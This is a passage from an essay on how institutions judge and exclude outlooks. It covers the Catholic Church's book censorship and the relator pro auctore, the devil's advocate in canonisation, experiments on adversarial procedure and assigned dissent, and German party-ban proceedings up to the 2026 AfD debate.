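The Congregation dismissed some cases, including the one against Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Someone had denounced the book as Protestant poison after an Italian translation reached the Papal States. One consultor, who had apparently not read it, argued for a ban and, Expatica reports, took the novel for a coded appeal for revolution. Another consultor, who had read it in English, pointed out that the Church itself taught that all people descend from Adam and Eve, and that popes had condemned the slave trade.

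This is good evidence for the value of a second reader, but the second consultor won by showing that the novel agreed with Catholic teaching. A defender of a book that really did contradict that teaching could not have made that argument.

The Congregation also considered a popular German guide to good manners by Adolph Knigge, a Freemason who based his advice on reason instead of Christian morality. One consultor wanted to ban it. The other replied that the Church would look ridiculous if it banned a book on manners, and that ended the discussion. The outcome was sensible, but the argument was about the Church's reputation and had little to do with whether the charge was true.

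Officials examined Hitler's *Mein Kampf* for three years and never banned it, although in 1934 they had banned *The Myth of the 20th Century* by the Nazi ideologue Alfred Rosenberg. Wolf argued in *America* that they regarded Hitler as a lawful ruler and followed St Paul's teaching that state authority comes from God. Some of their criticism of the book appeared in Pius XI's 1937 encyclical on the Church in Nazi Germany. Later in 2005, however, Expatica reported that the historians were still not sure why the examination had ended. If the officials held back because Hitler was chancellor, his power protected a book they might otherwise have condemned. Because the process was secret, nobody outside could ask them to justify treating the two books differently.

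The bans usually appeared without reasons. Boudinhon, a French canon lawyer, concluded that readers therefore had to presume a banned book was gravely harmful until they had evidence to the contrary. Yet the list included books with minor faults, such as a collection of papal documents that lacked one papal bull. A reader who saw only the title and the ban could easily mistake a technical fault for a serious heresy.

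Betten argues that secrecy let consultors speak freely and protected an author's reputation while the case was open. An author whom the Congregation cleared had never faced a public accusation. The officials could have kept both advantages by deliberating in private and publishing reasons only for bans. Benedict allowed the secretary to send the criticisms to an author who asked for them, without naming the denouncer or the reviewer, but this was of little use to authors who did not know about the case.

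### Can one judge a book without its author?

Betten gives three arguments for not hearing authors. The first is that readers have only the book. An author cannot accompany every copy to explain obscure passages, and a book that needs such explaining should not have been printed. The second, which comes from Benedict, is that so many examiners are unlikely to miss anything the author could say. The third is that a ban protects readers and does not punish the author. If the Church wanted to judge the author's personal beliefs, it would use a different tribunal with a full opportunity for defence.

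Betten therefore holds that the Church may condemn a book after its author's death, and that the author's later repentance makes no difference: "A book remains what it is independently of its author."

This is probably the strongest argument for judging an outlook without hearing the people who hold it. One believer's sincerity doesn't settle what a doctrine teaches, and neither does a promise from a believer who has no control over the others. A sympathetic spokesperson might also describe the doctrine as much milder than most of its followers understand it to be.

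The argument is weaker as a reason for refusing a hearing. An author may know which passage answers an objection, or notice that a reviewer has relied on a bad translation. These points concern the text, and readers could check them. Benedict's own rules also considered more than the book, since they required reviewers to read an ambiguous sentence more generously if its author was a Catholic in good standing.

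The archives count against the second argument. One consultor judging *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had apparently not read it. The other made up for this, but the Congregation was partly lucky to have an adviser who knew the book in English and was willing to defend it. Betten wrote that in more than three centuries people had accused the Roman departments of practically only one mistake, condemning Galileo for teaching that the Earth moves. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the reasons for most decisions were secret and outsiders had little chance of finding other mistakes.

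In Betten's account, Galileo bore the burden of proof. Cardinal Bellarmine told him that the Church would give up its traditional reading of certain biblical passages if he could produce convincing proof. Galileo had only a probable case, so the traditional reading stood and the condemnation followed. Betten thinks it reasonable to keep an old interpretation until someone disproves it. But the Church could have kept its interpretation and still let Galileo argue for the alternative. Requiring him to prove his theory before he could defend it made it harder for anyone to develop the proof.

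As for the third argument, Betten calls a condemnation a warning to readers, but he also writes that reading a forbidden book was a mortal sin, even for a Catholic whom it could not harm, which makes the condemnation an order. Betten admits that the author could lose money, and Benedict admitted that a ban could indirectly damage the author's reputation, but an author whose book was on the list normally kept other rights. When an outlook loses its share of resources or its influence over an arrangement, the people who hold it suffer the loss, so the distinction between judging the idea and penalising its holders no longer applies.

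Unlike a printed book, an outlook can also change. Its holders can reinterpret a teaching or abandon it, as most Mormons did with plural marriage. Someone deciding whether to exclude the outlook needs to know which version people hold now and whether they are likely to keep it. The holders are an obvious source of evidence on both questions. Betten's argument therefore supports hearing other witnesses as well as the holders, and appointing a defender when nobody can speak for the outlook, but it doesn't support deciding without any input from the holders.

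### The author's defender since 1971

In 1965 Paul VI turned the Holy Office into the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith and required it to hear an author before condemning a book. The Congregation's new rules of 1971, *The Norms for doctrinal investigation*, created a permanent post for the kind of defender Benedict had only wished for, the *relator pro auctore* (reporter on behalf of the author). The role is almost the opposite of that of the Promoter of the Faith, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

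Under the 1971 rules, the Congregation's staff meeting chose two experts to study a text and a relator to defend its author. The relator could see every document in the case, spoke first when the consultors met, and could answer their criticisms, but left the room while they drew up their conclusions. The cardinals then considered the case. If they found errors, the author had one month to reply in writing, and might have to attend a meeting with the Congregation's representatives.

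The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Regulations for Doctrinal Examination*, which replaced these rules in 1997, give the author more help. The author's bishop can attend the consultors' meeting. If the Congregation decides to object, the author receives a list of the propositions it considers wrong or dangerous, an argument against them, and the documents needed for a defence, with names withheld. The author has three months to reply and may choose an adviser, subject to the bishop's approval. The adviser can take an active part in any meeting with the Congregation's delegates. If the reply raises new doctrinal points, the consultors may consider the case again, possibly with the adviser present.

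These are substantial improvements on the 1753 rules. An author who receives a numbered list of propositions can answer them one by one, which is hardly possible when a ban comes without reasons. The relator protects the author less than the title suggests. The Congregation examining the author also appoints the relator, and the author has no say in the choice. The relator has to bring out the text's merits and help to interpret it correctly, but also has to assess the influence of the author's opinions. A defence lawyer would not normally have that duty, and an honest assessment could hurt the author's case.

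De Paolis, who was a consultor to the Congregation, defends the arrangement in *Canonical Observations on the New Regulations*. He says the Congregation appoints the relator because at this stage it is still exploring what the author thinks and has not yet decided whether to act. But the internal stage goes further than exploration. By the time the author sees the objections, the consultors have voted on whether the text contains errors, the cardinals have settled which objections to raise, and the pope has considered their decision, so the author has to change the minds of people who have already reached a view.

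De Paolis also points out that nobody could call the process hasty, because cases take years and involve so many people. This is a good answer to complaints about speed, but theologians who criticise the process more often object that the same body investigates, accuses and judges. The 1997 rules do leave all three tasks with the Congregation. Anonymous complaints are a further difficulty, because an author who does not know who complained cannot show that the person had a grudge.

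The Congregation can also use an urgent procedure when a text is "clearly and certainly erroneous" and its spread has caused or could cause grave harm. A commission identifies the errors, the cardinals confirm them and the pope approves. The author receives the list only after this, with a request to correct the errors within two months. The bishop may ask the author for a written explanation and send it to the cardinals, but the urgent rules do not provide for a relator. The Congregation therefore has to decide that the error is certain before anyone has argued for the author. People who want to exclude an outlook will often believe that its faults are obvious and urgent, so a similar exception in another procedure could easily become the usual route.

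Neither route offers an independent appeal. If an author does not correct the errors satisfactorily and the cardinals conclude that the offence is heresy, apostasy or schism, the Congregation declares the penalty that Church law imposes automatically. The author has no recourse against that declaration. Pope Francis renamed the Congregation the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith in 2022, but the 1997 regulations appear to still be in force.

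## The devil's advocate in making saints, and experiments on assigned opposition

The Church usually condemned books without hearing anyone in their defence, but it was more careful when making saints. For about 350 years it had an official, the Promoter of the Faith, whose duty was to argue against candidates for sainthood. He is better known as the devil's advocate. He had to object whatever he privately thought of the candidate, which raises the question of how useful opposition is when it is assigned.

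### What the promoter did

From the thirteenth century the Church investigated candidates through a *contradictorium*, in which two opposing parties argued before an impartial judge. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, dates the first permanent promoter to 1631, when Urban VIII appointed Antonio Cerri. According to the encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, Clement XI separated the office from that of fiscal advocate in 1708 and gave it to Prospero Lambertini. Lambertini later became Benedict XIV and wrote the 1753 rules for judging books.

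Catholic Online's *Promotor Fidei* describes the promoter's main task as preventing rash decisions about a candidate's miracles or virtues. All the documents in a case had to go to the promoter, who checked that the investigators had followed the law and collected all the useful evidence. The promoter then wrote objections, which the candidate's supporters had to answer in writing.

The promoter did not need to be persuasive, because he had full access to the records and the supporters had to answer his objections. Suppose the records showed that a patient had begun to recover before anyone prayed to the candidate. Once the promoter pointed this out, the supporters had to explain the dates, even if everyone knew the promoter admired the candidate.

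The devil's advocate argued against granting an honour, so a candidate who failed was denied only the title. When the proposal is to exclude someone, the equivalent official would argue for that person, as the *relator pro auctore* has done for Catholic authors since 1971.

### The 1983 reform

John Paul II rewrote the procedure in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (1983). Bishops now collect the evidence locally and send it to Rome, where an official called a relator prepares the written case with an outside collaborator. Historians examine it if the case is old or difficult. Theologians vote on it, then cardinals and bishops vote, and the pope decides.

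John Paul II kept the office of the Promoter of the Faith, or devil's advocate, but dropped its duty to oppose. Barro and McCleary (2017), in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, write less accurately that he eliminated it. The Promoter now chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report on it. Gray notes that the law no longer explicitly requires opposition, and argues that the old principle of two contending parties would still make the examination more thorough.

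Alberto Royo, who now holds the office, told Catholic News Agency in *Meet the modern-day devil's advocate in the process of canonization* that the old process was barely distinguishable from a court case, and that the growth of history and psychology called for other kinds of expertise. This is fair, since a historian may spot a forged letter that a lawyer would miss. Royo also said, in the text that Catholic World Report carries, that the idea behind the office "is the same". That is harder to accept, because someone who chairs a meeting and votes on the result may raise objections, but nobody can accuse them of failing in their duty if they don't.

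### Did losing the opponent produce more saints?

John Paul II canonised 482 people, compared with about 300 in the previous 600 years, according to the Pew Research Center. This increase does not by itself show that the Church made saints more freely once nobody had to argue against them. In *Martyrs and Confessors*, McCleary and Barro (2022) give a nearly identical total and divide it between martyrs, who were killed out of hatred of the faith, and confessors, who lived virtuously and died in other ways.

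| Period | Confessors canonised | Martyrs canonised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1901–1977 | 88 | 86 |
| John Paul II, 1978–2005 | 81 | 403 |
| Benedict XVI, 2005–2013 | 42 | 2 |
| Francis, 2013 to early 2022 | 50 | 849 |

Most of the jump under John Paul II comes from martyrs, whom popes often canonise in large groups. Francis's figure, for example, includes 813 people killed at Otranto in 1480. Three groups, from Korea, Vietnam and the Boxer Rebellion in China, account for 304 of John Paul II's 403. Earlier popes had beatified these three groups, the step before sainthood, under the old rules, so the reform could have eased only the last step for them.

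Confessors are a better test because the Church examines their lives one by one. Their canonisations rose from just over one a year in 1901–1977 to about three a year under John Paul II. Their beatifications rose much more, from 0.7 a year before 1978 to 12 a year.

But the promoter's new role was only one of several changes. McCleary and Barro credit two others in particular: the wait before a case could open fell from 50 years after death to 5, and the number of miracles required at each stage fell from two to one. Either could have increased the numbers even if a promoter had kept opposing every candidate.

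Papal policy also contributed to the rise. John Paul II wanted saints from parts of the world that had few. Barro and McCleary think he was also responding to competition from Pentecostal churches, and his successor, Benedict XVI, to secularisation. Allowing for the size of the Catholic population and other factors, they estimate that John Paul II beatified seven times as many confessors as earlier popes, and Benedict XVI four times as many. Benedict's whole reign and most of John Paul's fell under the 1983 rules, so the difference between them probably reflects their own choices. The reform as a whole very likely made the rise easier, but we can't tell from the figures how much of it came from removing the opponent. A larger number of saints wouldn't prove that more mistakes were made either, because there is no independent way to check who deserved the title.

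### Mill's two opinions of the devil's advocate

In *On Liberty*, Mill used the devil's advocate to illustrate his argument that surviving challenge gives us reason to trust an opinion. Even the Catholic Church, which he called the most intolerant of churches, would not canonise the holiest person until it had heard and weighed everything the devil could say against them.

Later in the same chapter, Mill adds that one has to hear the other side's arguments from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, not just from one's own teachers. If an important truth has no real opponents, he writes, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. So Mill treats an assigned opponent as a substitute for a real one. Psychologists have since tested both parts of this view.

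### Experiments with two sides

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, at the University of North Carolina, compared adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its own case, with inquisitorial procedure, in which the court takes charge of the evidence.

Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), describes an experiment that Allan Lind and others published in 1972. Students judged whether a man in a tavern fight had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 25 facts in his favour and 25 against. Some students heard one person read all 50, while others heard a "prosecutor" read the damaging facts and a "defence" lawyer read the rest. The researchers had also led half the students to expect guilt by showing them similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful.

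The format made no significant difference among students without this expectation, but biased students were more likely to find the man guilty when they heard one presenter rather than two. Having two presenters therefore weakened the students' existing prejudice, which is encouraging for people with an unpopular outlook.

Damaska objects that this was not a test of accuracy. The students took all 50 facts as true, and nobody knew the right verdict, so the biased students may have been correct. The single presenter was also not much like a European judge, who questions witnesses directly. Damaska proposes filming a staged crime, showing the film to witnesses, and checking which procedure recovered more of what had happened.

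In a second experiment, on how lawyers find evidence, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973, *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*) had 104 first-year law students buy facts about a case with points they believed were worth money. Some had to win for a client, while others had to help the judge reach a fair decision. When only a quarter of the facts favoured their side, the students with clients bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. When the evidence was balanced or favourable, having a client did not make them search significantly harder.

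This changed the evidence the judge heard. When the evidence was split 25–75, two neutral lawyers presented it accurately, but two partisans presented it as about 36–64, because the one with the weaker case had searched harder. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the judge heard evenly balanced evidence as a 60–40 split in the partisan's favour.

The 60–40 result matters most for exclusion. If the accusers have a committed prosecutor and the respondent has only an impartial official, balanced evidence may look to the decider like a case for exclusion. A committed defender would correct this, but can also make a justified exclusion look more doubtful than it is, which will sometimes lead to a wrongful admission.

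Adversarial procedure also seems fairer to the people it judges. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, researchers put 111 male undergraduates on trial for something the students knew they had not done, and the students considered the adversarial version fairer. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Procedural Justice* (1977), a review of Thibaut and Walker's book, report the same preference among students in the United States, England, France and Germany. They find the French and German results impressive because those students had not grown up with adversarial courts. But they complain that the experiments' inquisitorial procedure was sometimes a parody of real European trials, which have lawyers on both sides who can ask their own questions after the judge has finished.

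### Pretending to disagree

Thibaut and Walker compared one side with two. Other researchers have asked whether it matters that the second side means what it says.

Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it showed that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, write that groups do better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. They say the same of dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a complete rival plan based on different assumptions.

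The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant favoured low compensation in a legal case and learned that two other people agreed. In some groups another person argued for high compensation, either out of real conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

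The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced. They tried three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, surprisingly even the last. This suggests that announcing that somebody is playing a role weakens the effect even when the person believes the position they argue.

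In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. But Nemeth also says that a single challenger frees others from a unanimous majority, even when the challenger is wrong.

These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no opponent, while Nemeth compared one with a real opponent. Together they roughly support Mill's ranking. But Nemeth's first experiment also suggests that a group that has listened to a devil's advocate may end up more confident in its view without having reconsidered it.

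Advocates soon become biased towards their own side. Spamann (2024) gave law students a side to argue on a legal question and found that their predictions about the case soon leaned towards that side. Reminding them to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that playing an adversarial role also distorts how people interpret evidence. This bias may help an appointed defender work hard for an outlook they don't hold. It also makes them a poor judge of whether the outlook is safe, so one person should not do both jobs.

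### Defending an outlook that nobody in the room holds

People who hold the outlook should speak for it whenever they can, because they know it best and their sincerity seems to make others think harder. If none of them can attend, because they are dead, in hiding or not yet born, an appointed defender is much better than nobody. The defender will need time and money to look for evidence, since in Lind's experiment the weaker side gained by searching harder.

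A defender whom nobody quite believes also needs something like the promoter's right to a written answer. If the decider has to reply to each objection and publish the replies, outsiders can see whether anyone took the defence seriously. This works best for factual objections, such as a mistranslated text or a misattributed crime. It works less well for the objection that the accusers have misunderstood what the outlook means to its followers, because outsiders may not notice the misunderstanding either.

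If a value system has followers, they should choose its defender. In one of the studies that Diamond and Zeisel review, participants' satisfaction rose by similar amounts when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer worked for the client instead of the court, and when the client had picked the lawyer. Observers cared only whether there were two lawyers. A procedure with an officially chosen defender could therefore look fair to the public while the people facing exclusion did not trust it.

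### Skill, money and truth

In an adversarial contest, the better or richer advocate may win with the worse case. Damaska lists several ways this can happen without anyone behaving unethically. Each side leaves out facts that hurt it, and lawyers who rehearse a witness can alter what the witness remembers. A good cross-examiner can make reliable testimony look doubtful, and a passive judge may never get to ask the question that would settle the matter.

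Money can affect experts too. UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom* describes a study in which 118 people attended two days of training in return for paid work assessing sexual offenders. Those who came back to do the work all received the same four files, but half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the offenders higher scores.

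The benefit to the weaker side in Lind's experiment may also depend on resources. Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case. An overworked public defender with fifty cases might give up on the hopeless ones and spend the time on those that could be won. The defender of a widely hated outlook would face the same temptation.

All this is a good argument against leaving the contest to the market, but a weaker one for leaving everything to an official investigator. As Damaska acknowledges, a judge who studies the file in advance forms a theory of the case and tends to notice whatever fits it. If the file is lopsided, neutral lawyers pass the imbalance on. Wealthy accusers also keep their advantage when the defender is gone, because they can still pay for the research that fills the file.

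A mixed procedure looks more promising, and Diamond and Zeisel suspect that the best arrangement lies between the extremes. A public fund could pay both sides equally, and the rules could require each side to disclose the evidence that hurts its case. The decider could question witnesses and appoint experts who don't know which side their findings will help. The side with the more talented advocate would still have an edge, but the outcome would depend much less on who could afford to hire one.

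## Banning political parties in Germany

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can dissolve a political party after hearing both sides in public. It considers what the party wants as well as what its members do, so the procedure comes closer than most legal procedures to judging an outlook. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes that the Court has banned only two parties in 75 years, both in the 1950s. Germans are now debating whether to seek a third ban.

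### Militant democracy

Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who had emigrated to the United States, made the classic case for banning political parties in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* (1937). He thought fascism was mainly a technique for winning power. Fascists used free speech and elections to get into office and then abolished both. In his view, democracies that tolerated this on principle were helping to destroy themselves. He wanted them to outlaw private armies, political uniforms and, if necessary, whole parties.

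The drafters of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, drew a similar lesson from Hitler's rise. Article 21 lets anyone found a party, but declares a party unconstitutional if, "by reason of its aims or the behaviour of its adherents", it seeks to abolish or undermine the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the state's survival. This puts into law what Rawls called containing unreasonable doctrines. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) calls a ban the sharpest weapon a democracy has against an organised enemy, and a double-edged one.

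### From application to judgment

Only the federal government and the two chambers of the legislature, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can apply for a ban on a national party. The Court first lets the party reply in writing, then decides whether the application is admissible and has enough support to justify a full hearing. At the hearing, the judges can question witnesses, experts and party officials. A decision against the party needs a two-thirds majority of the eight-member panel, or six votes, so three judges can prevent a ban. The Court then publishes its reasons, which in 2017 ran to more than 900 numbered paragraphs.

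A ban dissolves the party and forbids anyone to create a substitute. The Court can also confiscate the party's assets. If the Court rejects an application on its merits, the applicants need new facts before they can apply again. The statute has no corresponding procedure for a banned party that has changed and wants to return.

Until the Court has ruled, no official may act against a party's existence, however hostile the party is to the constitution. This protects small parties from the government of the day. But the people who decide whether to apply for a ban are mostly the party's electoral rivals. The National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that twice faced ban proceedings, complained that larger parties could shelter behind the state bodies that had the right to apply. The judges did not accept that this prevented the case from proceeding.

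The NPD had also asked the Federal Constitutional Court to declare that it was not unconstitutional. The Court refused because the law provides no such proceedings, as its *Applications made by the NPD against Bundestag, Bundesrat and Federal Government unsuccessful* (2013) explains. A party can therefore spend years under public suspicion without being able to force a decision. Lawyers also debate how much political discretion the three bodies have when the evidence seems strong, and Koch examines this question in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD*.

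### The two bans of the 1950s

Former Nazis founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1949, and it won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Court banned it the following year, and its members of parliament lost their seats. A party that plans to abolish democracy rarely says so in its programme, so the judges inferred the SRP's aims from its leaders, internal organisation and language, all of which resembled those of the Nazi party.

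The case against the Communist Party (KPD) took almost five years. The judges read Marxist-Leninist writings to establish what the party wanted, much as the Roman consultors had read suspect books. In their 1956 judgment they held that, to be banned, a party had to take an actively combative, aggressive attitude towards the constitution's principles as well as reject them. This made a ban harder to obtain, but the judges also held that they could ban a party with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The KPD had won only 2.2% of the vote in 1953.

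Germany never lifted the ban on the KPD. In 1968 communists founded a new party with a slightly different name, the DKP, and the authorities left it alone. West Germany had in effect readmitted the communist outlook, but only because officials chose not to enforce the rule against substitutes for banned parties.

### Informants in the leadership

In 2001 the government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban the NPD. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, attributes their failure chiefly to intelligence informants in the party's upper ranks. The applicants had quoted antisemitic writings by one former official who turned out to have been a paid informant for decades.

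Seven judges took part in the 2003 decision. Four wanted to continue and three thought the informants made a fair trial impossible. Continuing required six votes because it would have been a decision against the NPD, so the case ended without any finding about the party's aims.

An informant in a party's leadership compromises both the party's defence and the evidence against it. If someone paid by the state helped to write an extremist speech, the judges cannot tell whether it expresses what the party wants. The Federal Constitutional Court set strict rules in 2017, drawing heavily on a 2003 opinion by three of its judges. The state must stop using informants on the party's federal and regional executive committees by the time it announces that it will apply for a ban. It may not rely substantially on material that informants played a crucial part in producing, or use intelligence about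 the party's legal strategy against it. The applicant has to show that its evidence is free of informants' influence. If doubts remain after the Court has investigated, the judges cannot use the material.

These rules were easier for the state to meet than they appear. Interior ministers and other officials signed statements that they had withdrawn their informants. The judges treated these statements as credible unless the NPD could cast serious doubt on them, and accepted redacted documents. The NPD had trouble challenging the claim because it could hardly investigate a secret service. The judges also allowed for a case to continue despite a serious violation if the need for protection clearly outweighed it. Judges are more tempted to use this exception the more dangerous they already believe a party to be.

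### A party too weak to ban

The Bundesrat applied again in December 2013. The NPD said it could not afford a lawyer, and the Court referred it to legal aid. When the Bundesrat submitted an anonymous list of criminal convictions among NPD leaders, the Court said the list could not serve as evidence. The Bundesrat then supplied the names, and the judges obtained the files in 54 of the 57 cases. In March 2016 they heard the two sides, experts and NPD officials over three days.

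Their judgment sets out what an applicant has to prove:

- The party's aims conflict with human dignity, democracy or the rule of law, understood as the few principles that a free state cannot do without. A party may campaign for a monarchy or the end of federalism, because other free countries have kings or central governments.
- The aims belong to the party itself. Judges can usually attribute leaders' statements to it, but an ordinary member's remarks count only if the party approved or tolerated them.
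- The party works systematically towards these aims. Holding an ideology is not enough.
- Specific and weighty evidence suggests that the party could succeed. This last requirement is often called potentiality.

The NPD met the first three conditions. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, in which everyone else would lose most of their rights, and it was working towards this according to a plan. But it had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election, held no seats in any state parliament and had fewer than 6,000 members. The other parties refused to cooperate with it. The judges unanimously rejected the application because they saw no sign that the NPD could succeed.

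In its summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the Federal Constitutional Court says openly that it no longer follows the KPD judgment on this point, and that a party's potential can come from intimidation as well as votes. The NPD had tried to dominate particular places, but the judges found that it had succeeded only in Jamel, a tiny village, which they considered a special case. They left threats and violence elsewhere to the police and the criminal courts.

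Requiring potentiality is a sensible way to limit mistakes. Tolerating a party with no chance of success does little harm, whereas banning one by mistake takes away its supporters' political voice. The threshold is also fairly low, since success only has to be possible. But by the time a party has a real chance of power, a ban affects millions of voters and removes a serious competitor, which makes it harder to defend and more attractive to rivals.

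The test would also be riskier in a permanent division of the future. German judges can decline to ban a weak party because the state may apply again if the party grows. If nobody could reopen the division, the decider would have to predict whether a value system with few followers might ever become dangerous, and could probably never rule it out.

### Taking away the money

In 2017 the judges also noted that lawmakers could amend the constitution to create milder sanctions, and parliament did so within months. The new third paragraph of Article 21 lets the Court exclude a party from public funding and tax advantages if the party is "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the basic order. A ban requires the party to "seek" this, and the Court bases its potentiality test on that word.

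In January 2024 the Court excluded the NPD, by then called Die Heimat (The Homeland), from state funding for six years. The party sent nobody to the hearing. It already won too few votes to qualify for direct payments, so the tax advantages were probably the larger loss.

The applicants had less to prove than in 2017, because they no longer had to show that the party might achieve its aims. This lower standard seems fair because the penalty is milder, and taxpayers can reasonably object to financing a party that wants to take away their rights. The time limit is also an improvement, because the state has to apply again to extend the exclusion, whereas a banned party stays banned unless the law changes. There is still some risk that governments will use the milder sanction against parties that threaten nobody.

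### The AfD

Alternative for Germany (AfD) meets the potentiality requirement. It is the largest opposition party, and in December 2026 its candidate Ulrich Siegmund was standing to become premier of Saxony-Anhalt, which would make him the first AfD politician to lead a state government. The dispute is about the aims of the party as a whole.

So far the dispute over the Alternative for Germany (AfD) has mainly concerned the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), the domestic intelligence agency. In May 2025, after courts had upheld its treatment of the AfD as a suspected extremist group, the agency reclassified the party as "confirmed right-wing extremist". It argued that the AfD defined the German people by descent and did not regard citizens with family roots in Muslim countries as equals. The AfD sued three days later. Its complaints included that the agency had not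 heard the party before deciding and had released its report only after the lawsuit began.

In February 2026 an administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to suspend the new classification until the main case is decided. VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026) bases the decision on the standard of proof. A suspected case requires factual indications, while a confirmed one requires "sufficient certainty", which allows some remaining doubt because the agency is making a forecast. The judges were sufficiently certain that people within the AfD were working against the basic order, but not that this tendency dominated the party. State agencies had classified only five of the AfD's 16 regional associations as confirmed extremist.

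| Measure | Decided by | What the state has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected case | Intelligence agency, with court review | Factual indications of anti-constitutional activity |
| Confirmed extremist | Intelligence agency, with court review | Sufficient certainty that such activity shapes the whole party |
| Loss of public funding | Constitutional Court | The party is oriented towards undermining or abolishing the basic order |
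| Ban | Constitutional Court | The party systematically works towards this and could succeed |

Courts usually make only a rough check of the facts in urgent cases. The Cologne judges looked more closely because nobody could undo covert surveillance if the AfD later won the main case. The same reasoning would require an unusually thorough hearing before any irreversible exclusion. But the judges also held that the agency did not have to hear the party before classifying it. They added that the court case had in any event made up for the missing hearing, although by then the agency had already announced its classification to the public.

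The order also shows how hard it can be for a respondent to disown an aim. The AfD's 2025 election programme affirmed religious freedom and called integrated Muslims valued members of society. The judges gave this little weight because the same programme demanded a ban on minarets and on headscarves in public institutions. That is reasonable when specific demands contradict a general assurance. The agency went further and argued that a deliberately cautious programme proves nothing about a party's real aims. If accusers can dismiss every moderate statement as a disguise, a party that has really changed its mind cannot use its statements to show it.

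Other courts have sided with the state. A court in Hannover refused to suspend the upgraded classification of the AfD's Lower Saxony branch, according to the state's interior ministry (Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Inneres, 2026). Bavaria's higher administrative court refused leave to appeal against a judgment that let the state's agency observe the AfD (VGH München, *Beschluss v. 16.06.2026*, 2026). The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the main hearing in Cologne should begin on 10 March 2027.

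By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban on the AfD, though pressure to do so was growing. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported in August that at least 1,051 lawyers had demanded immediate proceedings in an open letter. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed proceeding against the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, beginning with four eastern state associations. Chancellor Friedrich Merz was sceptical about a ban but did not reject this proposal. Markus Söder, who leads the conservative CSU, warned that proceedings could turn the party into a martyr. In a May 2026 poll, 47% of respondents opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

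After the AfD's success in Saxony-Anhalt's September election, Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a joint federal and state working group to examine all the legal options. Campact, which campaigns for a ban, counted seven premiers willing to set one up (*AfD-Verbot*). Interior ministers discussed the AfD at their December conference in Hamburg, but the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the working group proposal did not reach the official agenda. Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects an application for a ban in 2027, according to MOZ's *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026).

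### European standards

The European Court of Human Rights has upheld a ban on a much more powerful party, Turkey's Islamist Welfare Party (Refah Partisi), which won about a fifth of the vote in the 1995 election and led the government from 1996 to 1997. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved it in 1998. In *Refah Partisi v Turkey* (2003), the European judges asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' acts and speeches were attributable to the party, and whether together these presented a model of society incompatible with democracy. They answered yes to all three, relying largely on speeches about Islamic law because the party's programme contained no plan to introduce it. They added that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to carry out its policies.

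The German judges consider their test fully compatible with the European Court's, but the two differ. German law does not require a specific danger, let alone an imminent one. The European Court also asks whether a ban is proportionate, while German judges must dissolve a party once it meets the conditions in Article 21.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, sets a stricter test for bans than either court. Its 1999 guidelines would allow bans only on parties that use violence or advocate it to overthrow the democratic order, and only if milder measures would not suffice. The NPD made a similar argument in 2017, and the German judges replied that Article 21 is meant to stop a danger from arising. Germany could ban a party that peacefully campaigned to strip a minority of the vote if the party had a chance of winning, but the guidelines would not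 allow such a ban.

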